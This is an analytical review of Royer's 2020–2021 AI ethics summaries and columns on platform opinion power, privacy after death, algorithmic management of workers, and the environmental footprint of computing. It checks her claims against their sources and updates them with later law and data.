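Natali Helberger's paper concerns "opinion power", the German Federal Constitutional Court's term for the media's ability to influence what individuals and the public think. German law treats concentrated opinion power as a danger to democracy. As Royer summarized the argument in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's January 2021 report, social media platforms hold this power themselves, as well as carrying the opinions of others. Laws meant to restrain platforms by ordering them to remove misinformation, under threat of fines, also make them responsible for deciding what people may say, which can entrench their control over public debate. Helberger would rather disperse the power,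 for example by adapting the laws that limit how much of the media one company can own.

Royer wrote that Germany, France and the UK had all introduced such legislation, but the UK had only announced its plans by then. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023.

Her summary illustrates platforms' political power with a campaign in which Google urged Australians to oppose a law that would make it pay for news. The next episode in that dispute supports Helberger's argument better, because Facebook changed what people could read instead of trying to persuade them. In February 2021, it blocked news for its millions of Australian users for about a week while it negotiated over the same law.

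Royer's other main example, Facebook's part in spreading hatred against the Rohingya in Myanmar, is a problem for Helberger's argument. Many people would conclude that Facebook should have removed far more, which would have meant using the power that Helberger wants to reduce. Helberger proposes creating rival sources of power so that no platform governs debate alone. That would limit the damage one company can do, but incitement can also spread on a small platform.

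The EU has since moved in both directions. Its Digital Services Act, in full effect since February 2024, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. The platforms still choose most of the measures, as in the arrangement Helberger criticized, though users can now challenge removals and outside researchers can obtain data. The European Media Freedom Act, largely in effect since August 2025, is closer to her proposal. It requires national authorities to assess how media mergers, including those involving online platforms, affect the diversity of opinion. This requirement doesn't cover a platform that builds its audience without buying another company.

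Private control is also an issue for services that do not carry political debate, such as Google Maps, the subject of Royer's *One Map to Rule Them All?* Rathore (2025) later objected in *We Need to Reimagine Digital Maps as Public Infrastructure. Here’s Why* that a company answerable only to its shareholders controls a service with over a billion monthly users, even though decades of publicly funded research made it possible.

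### Privacy after death

In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's April 2021 report, Royer summarized Edina Harbinja's paper on who should control the messages, photographs and accounts that people leave behind when they die. Harbinja argues that privacy matters because it protects autonomy, a person's ability to direct their own life. The law already extends autonomy beyond death by letting people decide in a will who receives their property, and Harbinja argues that they should be able to make similar decisions about their online lives.

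The main argument against her is that the dead cannot be harmed. She replies that the same reasoning would rule out wills, since a dead person cannot suffer if the wrong relative gets the house. This is a good answer to the claim that the wishes of the dead never count, but it leaves open how much they should count against the needs of the living. In 2018, Germany's highest civil court treated a dead user's Facebook account as part of her estate and gave her parents access to it. They hoped it would reveal whether she had killed herself. Treating accounts as property can therefore give heirs access to private messages that the owner might have kept from them.

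Royer saw a related difficulty in determining who owns messages and comments, since they often involve several people. She also warned against letting European and North American norms dictate the answer. A theory that starts from one individual's wishes doesn't obviously solve either problem.

Technology companies had already made their own rules. Since 2013, Google has let users choose who receives their data if their account becomes inactive, and Facebook lets them name a "legacy contact" to manage their page. Harbinja noted that it is unclear whether this contact or the user's legal heirs have the stronger claim.

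Royer opened with a Microsoft patent for a chatbot that would imitate a dead person using their messages, images and voice data. The law still offers most people little protection against this. The EU's main data protection law covers only the living, although Royer reported that 12 member states had added rules for the dead. California has restricted digital replicas of dead people in films and recordings since January 2025, but only if their voice or likeness had commercial value when they died.

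## Her columns on algorithmic managers and the environmental cost of AI

In her February 2021 column, Royer criticized companies for letting software manage their staff, and in her April column she asked how AI systems harm the environment, from their creation to their disposal. Her argument that employers must take responsibility for their software has held up better than her claim that software lacks the abilities a manager needs. Several of her examples contain wrong or doubtful details.

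### Software in place of a manager

Royer began "The Artificiality of AI" by complaining that people who discuss AI concentrate on the word "intelligence" and forget "artificial". People write the software, and a few companies patent, finance and sell it. Her best example is Uber Eats, which told couriers who complained about falling pay that it had "no manual control" over how many deliveries each of them received. But people at the company had chosen the app's rules for sharing out the work, and they could change them.

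She defined algorithmic management broadly, as software that schedules staff, allocates tasks, appraises performance or dismisses people, with or without a human involved. Target's staff timetables and UPS's delivery routes fit this definition. Spotify's playlists, another of her examples, don't fit because they select songs for listeners rather than manage employees.

Royer saw algorithmic managers as a continuation of the work of Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch, divided their jobs into simple motions and set a pace for each. By her account, workers who fell behind lost their jobs. She left out that Taylor offered higher pay for higher output. In the best-known story from his 1911 book, a labourer at Bethlehem Steel almost quadrupled the iron he loaded, from 12.5 to 47.5 tons a day, while his daily pay rose by about 60%, from $1.15 to $1.85.

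Royer's demand that governments intervene also has a precedent in the history of Taylor's methods. Workers at an army arsenal in Massachusetts walked out over stopwatch studies in 1911, and Congress barred the army from paying for such studies from 1915 until 1949.

Drivers often cannot tell how an app decides who gets a trip, whereas factory workers could see the stopwatch. Researchers had noticed this well before Royer's column. In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) examined how Uber and Lyft drivers responded to software that assigned and evaluated their work. For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark spent nine months studying Uber drivers, whom the company promoted as independent entrepreneurs. They concluded that Uber still had significant indirect control over the drivers, and that this control depended on the company knowing more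 than they did. Because workers cannot dispute a rule they cannot see, this secrecy is a more important departure from Taylor than the change from stopwatch to software.

### Checking her examples

Royer took her account of how drivers fight back from a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article by Mareike Möhlmann and Ola Henfridsson. According to *Gig economy study* (Cotton, 2019), the research consisted of interviews with drivers in New York and London and an analysis of thousands of forum posts. Some drivers logged off together so that the app would register a shortage and raise prices. Others picked up one passenger for a shared ride, then cancelled the rest of the trip to avoid detours.

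Interviews and forum posts are good evidence that these tactics exist, but they cannot show that drivers used them "frequently", as Royer wrote. She also described the tactics as a way to punish a multibillion-dollar company, in the spirit of Robin Hood. When prices surge, however, passengers pay more, and Uber takes a share of the fare.

Royer found a similar attitude among young Mexican programmers in Hector Beltran's *Code Work*, which she summarized in the July report of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021). Beltran did fieldwork between 2013 and 2017 at hackathons, where teams compete to build software within a time limit. The participants treated hacking as a way to find weak points in any system, including the practices of corrupt police officers. But many of their projects never received the money or support that city officials had guaranteed. Uber drivers are in a similar position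 because they can exploit the app's rules only until the company rewrites them.

Royer wrote that Amazon expected warehouse workers to pack 700 items an hour, but she did not say which job or building the figure came from. Amazon's targets vary by task and site, so no single figure applies to all its workers. Since 2022, California has required large warehouses to tell employees their quotas and has banned quotas that keep them from taking meal breaks or using the toilet.

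Royer made two errors about Amazon's wristband patent. Amazon applied for it in 2016 and received it in January 2018, but she wrote that the company filed it in 2018. She also said the band would vibrate when a worker's efficiency dropped. According to the patent, it would track the position of a worker's hand and vibrate to guide it to the right storage bin, though it could also have given Amazon a detailed record of workers' movements. Royer also cited an IBM patent for drones that bring coffee to tired people. Companies patent many things they never build, so neither patent shows how an employer treated anyone.

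Royer wrote again about software that monitors people's mental states in *The wellness industry's risky embrace of AI-driven mental health care*, an essay for the American think tank Brookings. It is about phone apps and wearable devices that try to detect emotions in order to treat conditions such as anxiety.

The column's economic argument rests on presenteeism, being at work but too unwell to do the job properly. Royer put its yearly cost at over $90 billion for American companies and £61 billion for British ones. Her subject was mental health, but by her definition those totals cover poor health of every kind. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2020 that presenteeism from poor mental health alone cost British employers between £27 billion and £29 billion. Neither Royer's totals nor Deloitte's estimate measures how much of the cost, if any, comes from management software.

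An experiment at the clothing retailer Gap supports her better. In 2018, researchers led by Joan Williams reported that sales rose by 7% in shops that gave staff more stable and predictable hours. The changes included an app that let employees swap shifts, so software was also part of the improvement.

### Ability and responsibility

Royer wrote that algorithms had "yet to match our complete range of cognitive abilities". This was true in 2021, but in late 2026 it is a poor reason to keep software out of management, because AI systems can read an employee's explanation, ask questions about it and weigh it against company policy. One of her examples was weak even at the time. A Target employee complained that the scheduling software could not know that someone had not seen their family all year. A simple program could have counted the holidays each person worked, so the fault lay in what the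 company chose to count.

Her argument about dignity and accountability applies however capable the software is. A driver dismissed by an app needs someone who must give reasons, can reverse the decision and is liable if it was unlawful. An AI system may write clearer reasons than a manager would, but nobody can sue it. More capable software could make the problem worse, because managers who trust it have less reason to check its decisions.

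Some of the benefits of algorithmic management that Royer dismissed as "purported" are real. Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms*, distinguish matching from control. An app that matches drivers with nearby passengers saves time for both, and human dispatchers could hardly do this as quickly across a large city. In 2019, economists led by M. Keith Chen, including one who worked for Uber, estimated that Uber's flexible hours let drivers gain more than twice as much from the work as they would have under less flexible arrangements. Cram, Wiener and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Impact of Algorithmic Control on Uber Drivers’ Technostress*, also allowed that drivers might experience some of the app's demands as a welcome challenge and others as a threat.

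Many managers who use such tools share some of Royer's worries. An OECD survey of managers at more than 6,000 companies in six countries, published in 2025, found that 90% of American companies used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. About 60% of the managers said the tools improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability, at 28%, followed closely by difficulty understanding the tools' logic and poor protection of workers' health. Managers are not the best source on how their staff feel, but they had little reason to exaggerate these concerns.

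### What the law now requires

Royer argued that a "human-in-the-loop", a person who approves or can override the software's decisions, was not enough. She wanted governments to amend labour law before companies introduced more of these systems. A Dutch case later supported her doubts. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in deactivating several drivers' accounts, so the drivers could use the protection against fully automated decisions in the EU's main data protection law. That protection had applied since 2018, which means European workers already had more legal help than her column suggests.

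She also did not mention an important British judgment. Warwick Business School's *Algorithmic management* described the research on Uber drivers while the company was appealing to the UK Supreme Court against a ruling that gave them employment rights. Uber lost on 19 February 2021, three days before Royer's column appeared. The judges based their decision, which entitled the drivers to the minimum wage and paid holidays, largely on how tightly the company controlled them through the app.

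The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to what Royer wanted. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. To keep people from simply approving whatever the software decides, the directive requires that those overseeing it have the training and authority to overrule it, and it forbids platforms from punishing them for doing so.

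However, the directive covers only digital labour platforms, so it does not protect the shop assistants and warehouse packers in Royer's column. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces.

### The whole life of an AI system

Royer (2021) began *The AI Junkyard* with Netflix, which had just published an estimate of its carbon footprint. An hour of streaming used as much energy as running a ceiling fan for four hours in North America or six in Europe. In a note on the same announcement in the July report, Gupta compared it to driving a car for a quarter of a mile, which emits about 100 grams of carbon dioxide in an average American car. Both writers pointed out that the effect of streaming depends on what viewers would otherwise have done. Gupta observed that this can work in Netflix's favour, since the alternative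 might be a late-night drive in an SUV rather than a walk.

Royer wanted such calculations to include the electricity for charging laptops, as well as faster internet connections, new devices and discarded ones. The electricity was the easiest of these to count. In a Netflix-funded study published in June 2021, the Carbon Trust, a British consultancy, included the electricity used by viewers' screens and routers and found that screens were the largest source of emissions. It did not count the manufacture and disposal of those devices, so her objection was sound on that point.

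More broadly, she proposed following an AI system from data collection to the end of its use. She took the idea of a "life cycle catalogue" from Eric Broda, who intended it to help a company's data scientists keep track of their data. Royer thought it could also provide checkpoints for legislators and citizens, but a company's internal record cannot do this unless the law gives outsiders access. The EU's AI Act provides limited access. Since August 2025, it has required most developers of new general-purpose AI models to document how much energy the models consume, though they need to show this only to regulators who ask.

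Royer's most original question was what happens when a system shuts down. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had posted her summary of Harbinja's work on privacy after death on 14 March 2021, three weeks before the column, and in the column she applied the same concern to companies. If Netflix shut down, it would have to dispose of its viewing records. Royer warned that outsiders could "easily" identify people by comparing anonymized records with profiles on the film website IMDb.

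This warning goes back to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who in 2008 studied ratings that Netflix had released from about half a million subscribers. They showed that eight ratings with approximate dates would single out 99% of the subscribers, even if two of the ratings were wrong. When they compared the data with the ratings of a few dozen IMDb users, they found two matches. The risk to a subscriber depended on how much that person had posted elsewhere.

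A failing company may also sell its data instead of destroying it. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, it sold its business, including its customers' genetic data, to a non-profit led by its co-founder.

Royer added that few reports had examined the effects of dismantling systems that people have come to rely on. Users felt one such effect in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. Many had grown attached to the model, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. An organization that abandons a system may also find that its staff have lost the skills the system replaced. Its records still contain the system's old decisions, which may mislead the next system trained on them.

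Royer offered this approach as an alternative to "alarmist views" about AI ending the human race, which she thought distorted people's understanding of what the systems could do. She did not argue against the warnings themselves. AI has become far more capable since then, and a full account of a system's pollution would not show whether people can control the system.

### How to calculate a program's emissions

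Four months before "The AI Junkyard", Royer had summarized a paper about measuring one part of this life cycle. Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye (2020), in *Green Algorithms*, introduced a free online calculator that estimates the greenhouse gases from any computing task. It uses two formulas:

Energy in kilowatt-hours = hours × (cores × watts per core × share of core capacity used + gigabytes of memory × watts per gigabyte) × overhead ÷ 1,000

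Emissions in grams = energy × carbon intensity

A core is a unit of a processor that carries out calculations. The overhead is the total power a data centre receives divided by the power its computers use. The world average in 2019 was 1.67, which means that cooling, lighting and other uses added 67% to the power used by the computers. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas released in producing one kilowatt-hour of electricity, expressed as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The paper uses a world average of 475 grams.

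One of the paper's examples is a three-week simulation of how radiation damages DNA. The table assumes that each core draws 10 watts and runs at full capacity. These assumptions reproduce the published result.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the processor | 12 cores × 10 watts | 120 watts |
| Power for memory | 10 gigabytes × 0.3725 watts | 3.7 watts |
| Energy for the computer | 123.7 watts × 504 hours ÷ 1,000 | 62.4 kWh |
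| Energy including overhead | 62.4 kWh × 1.67 | 104.1 kWh |
| Emissions | 104.1 kWh × 475 grams | 49.5 kilograms |

The researchers ran the simulation at 11 radiation energies, which raises its total emissions to 544 kilograms, slightly less than one passenger's share of a flight from New York to San Francisco. Repeated runs matter even more in machine learning, where developers may train a model hundreds of times while they adjust its settings. A single large run can also produce high emissions. Lannelongue and his co-authors used the same method to estimate that Google emitted 164 tonnes by training its Meena chatbot for 30 days on hardware that drew 288 kilowatts.

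Location can affect emissions more than any other factor. The DNA simulation would emit about 2 kilograms or less in Norway, but more than 80 in Australia. When Europe's weather forecasting centre planned to move its supercomputer from Britain to Italy, Lannelongue and colleagues calculated that emissions would rise by about 17% even though the new building would be more efficient, because Italy's electricity was more carbon-intensive. Using more processors can also increase emissions. In another physics simulation, going from 15 cores to 60 halved the running time but doubled the emissions.

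Royer (2020), in *Green Algorithms*, correctly described what goes into the calculation but included neither the formula nor a worked result. She also called the EU and China significant investors in data centres and high-performance computing facilities "which release around 100 megatonnes" of carbon dioxide a year. Readers could mistake this for the emissions of facilities in those two places, but the paper gives the figure for such facilities in general and compares it to American commercial aviation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reprinted the sentence unchanged in its April 2021 report.

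She concluded that society must consider whether the benefits of new systems far outweigh their environmental costs. Lannelongue later set a stricter test in Advanced Science News' *Measuring computers’ carbon footprint with “Green Algorithms”*, saying the benefits should outweigh the costs "for every single project, not only overall". By that test, the benefits of a useful medical model would not justify a wasteful model elsewhere.

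Royer reported three of the paper's technical limitations but omitted the one most relevant to her later column. The calculator ignores the manufacture, maintenance and disposal of hardware, because including them would be impractical and put off many users. In July 2026 slides, Lannelongue (2026) calls the result the "operational" footprint, meaning the footprint of running the hardware.

AI's energy use has grown since Royer wrote about it. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and that generating that electricity released about 180 megatonnes of carbon dioxide. The agency expected their electricity use to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI.

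Estimates of the emissions from a single chatbot answer depend heavily on what a company counts. In 2025, Google reported 0.03 grams for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant, while the French company Mistral reported 1.14 grams for an answer of about a page. The figures are not directly comparable, because Google lowered its figure to account for the clean electricity it buys and the answers may differ in length. Both companies counted hardware manufacturing, but Mistral's study came closer to what Royer had asked for because it also covered model training and mineral depletion. Training and running the model caused most of the emissions, while most of the mineral depletion came from other stages of its life cycle, mainly making the hardware.

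Researchers know less about what happens to the hardware afterwards. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could produce a total of 1.2 million to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030. That is small beside the 62 million tonnes of electronics the world discarded in 2022 alone. Less than a quarter of those 62 million tonnes went through documented recycling. Companies could reduce the waste by keeping their servers longer. But newer chips usually do the same work with less electricity, so a company that looked only at the Green Algorithms formula would have a reason to discard the old ones early.
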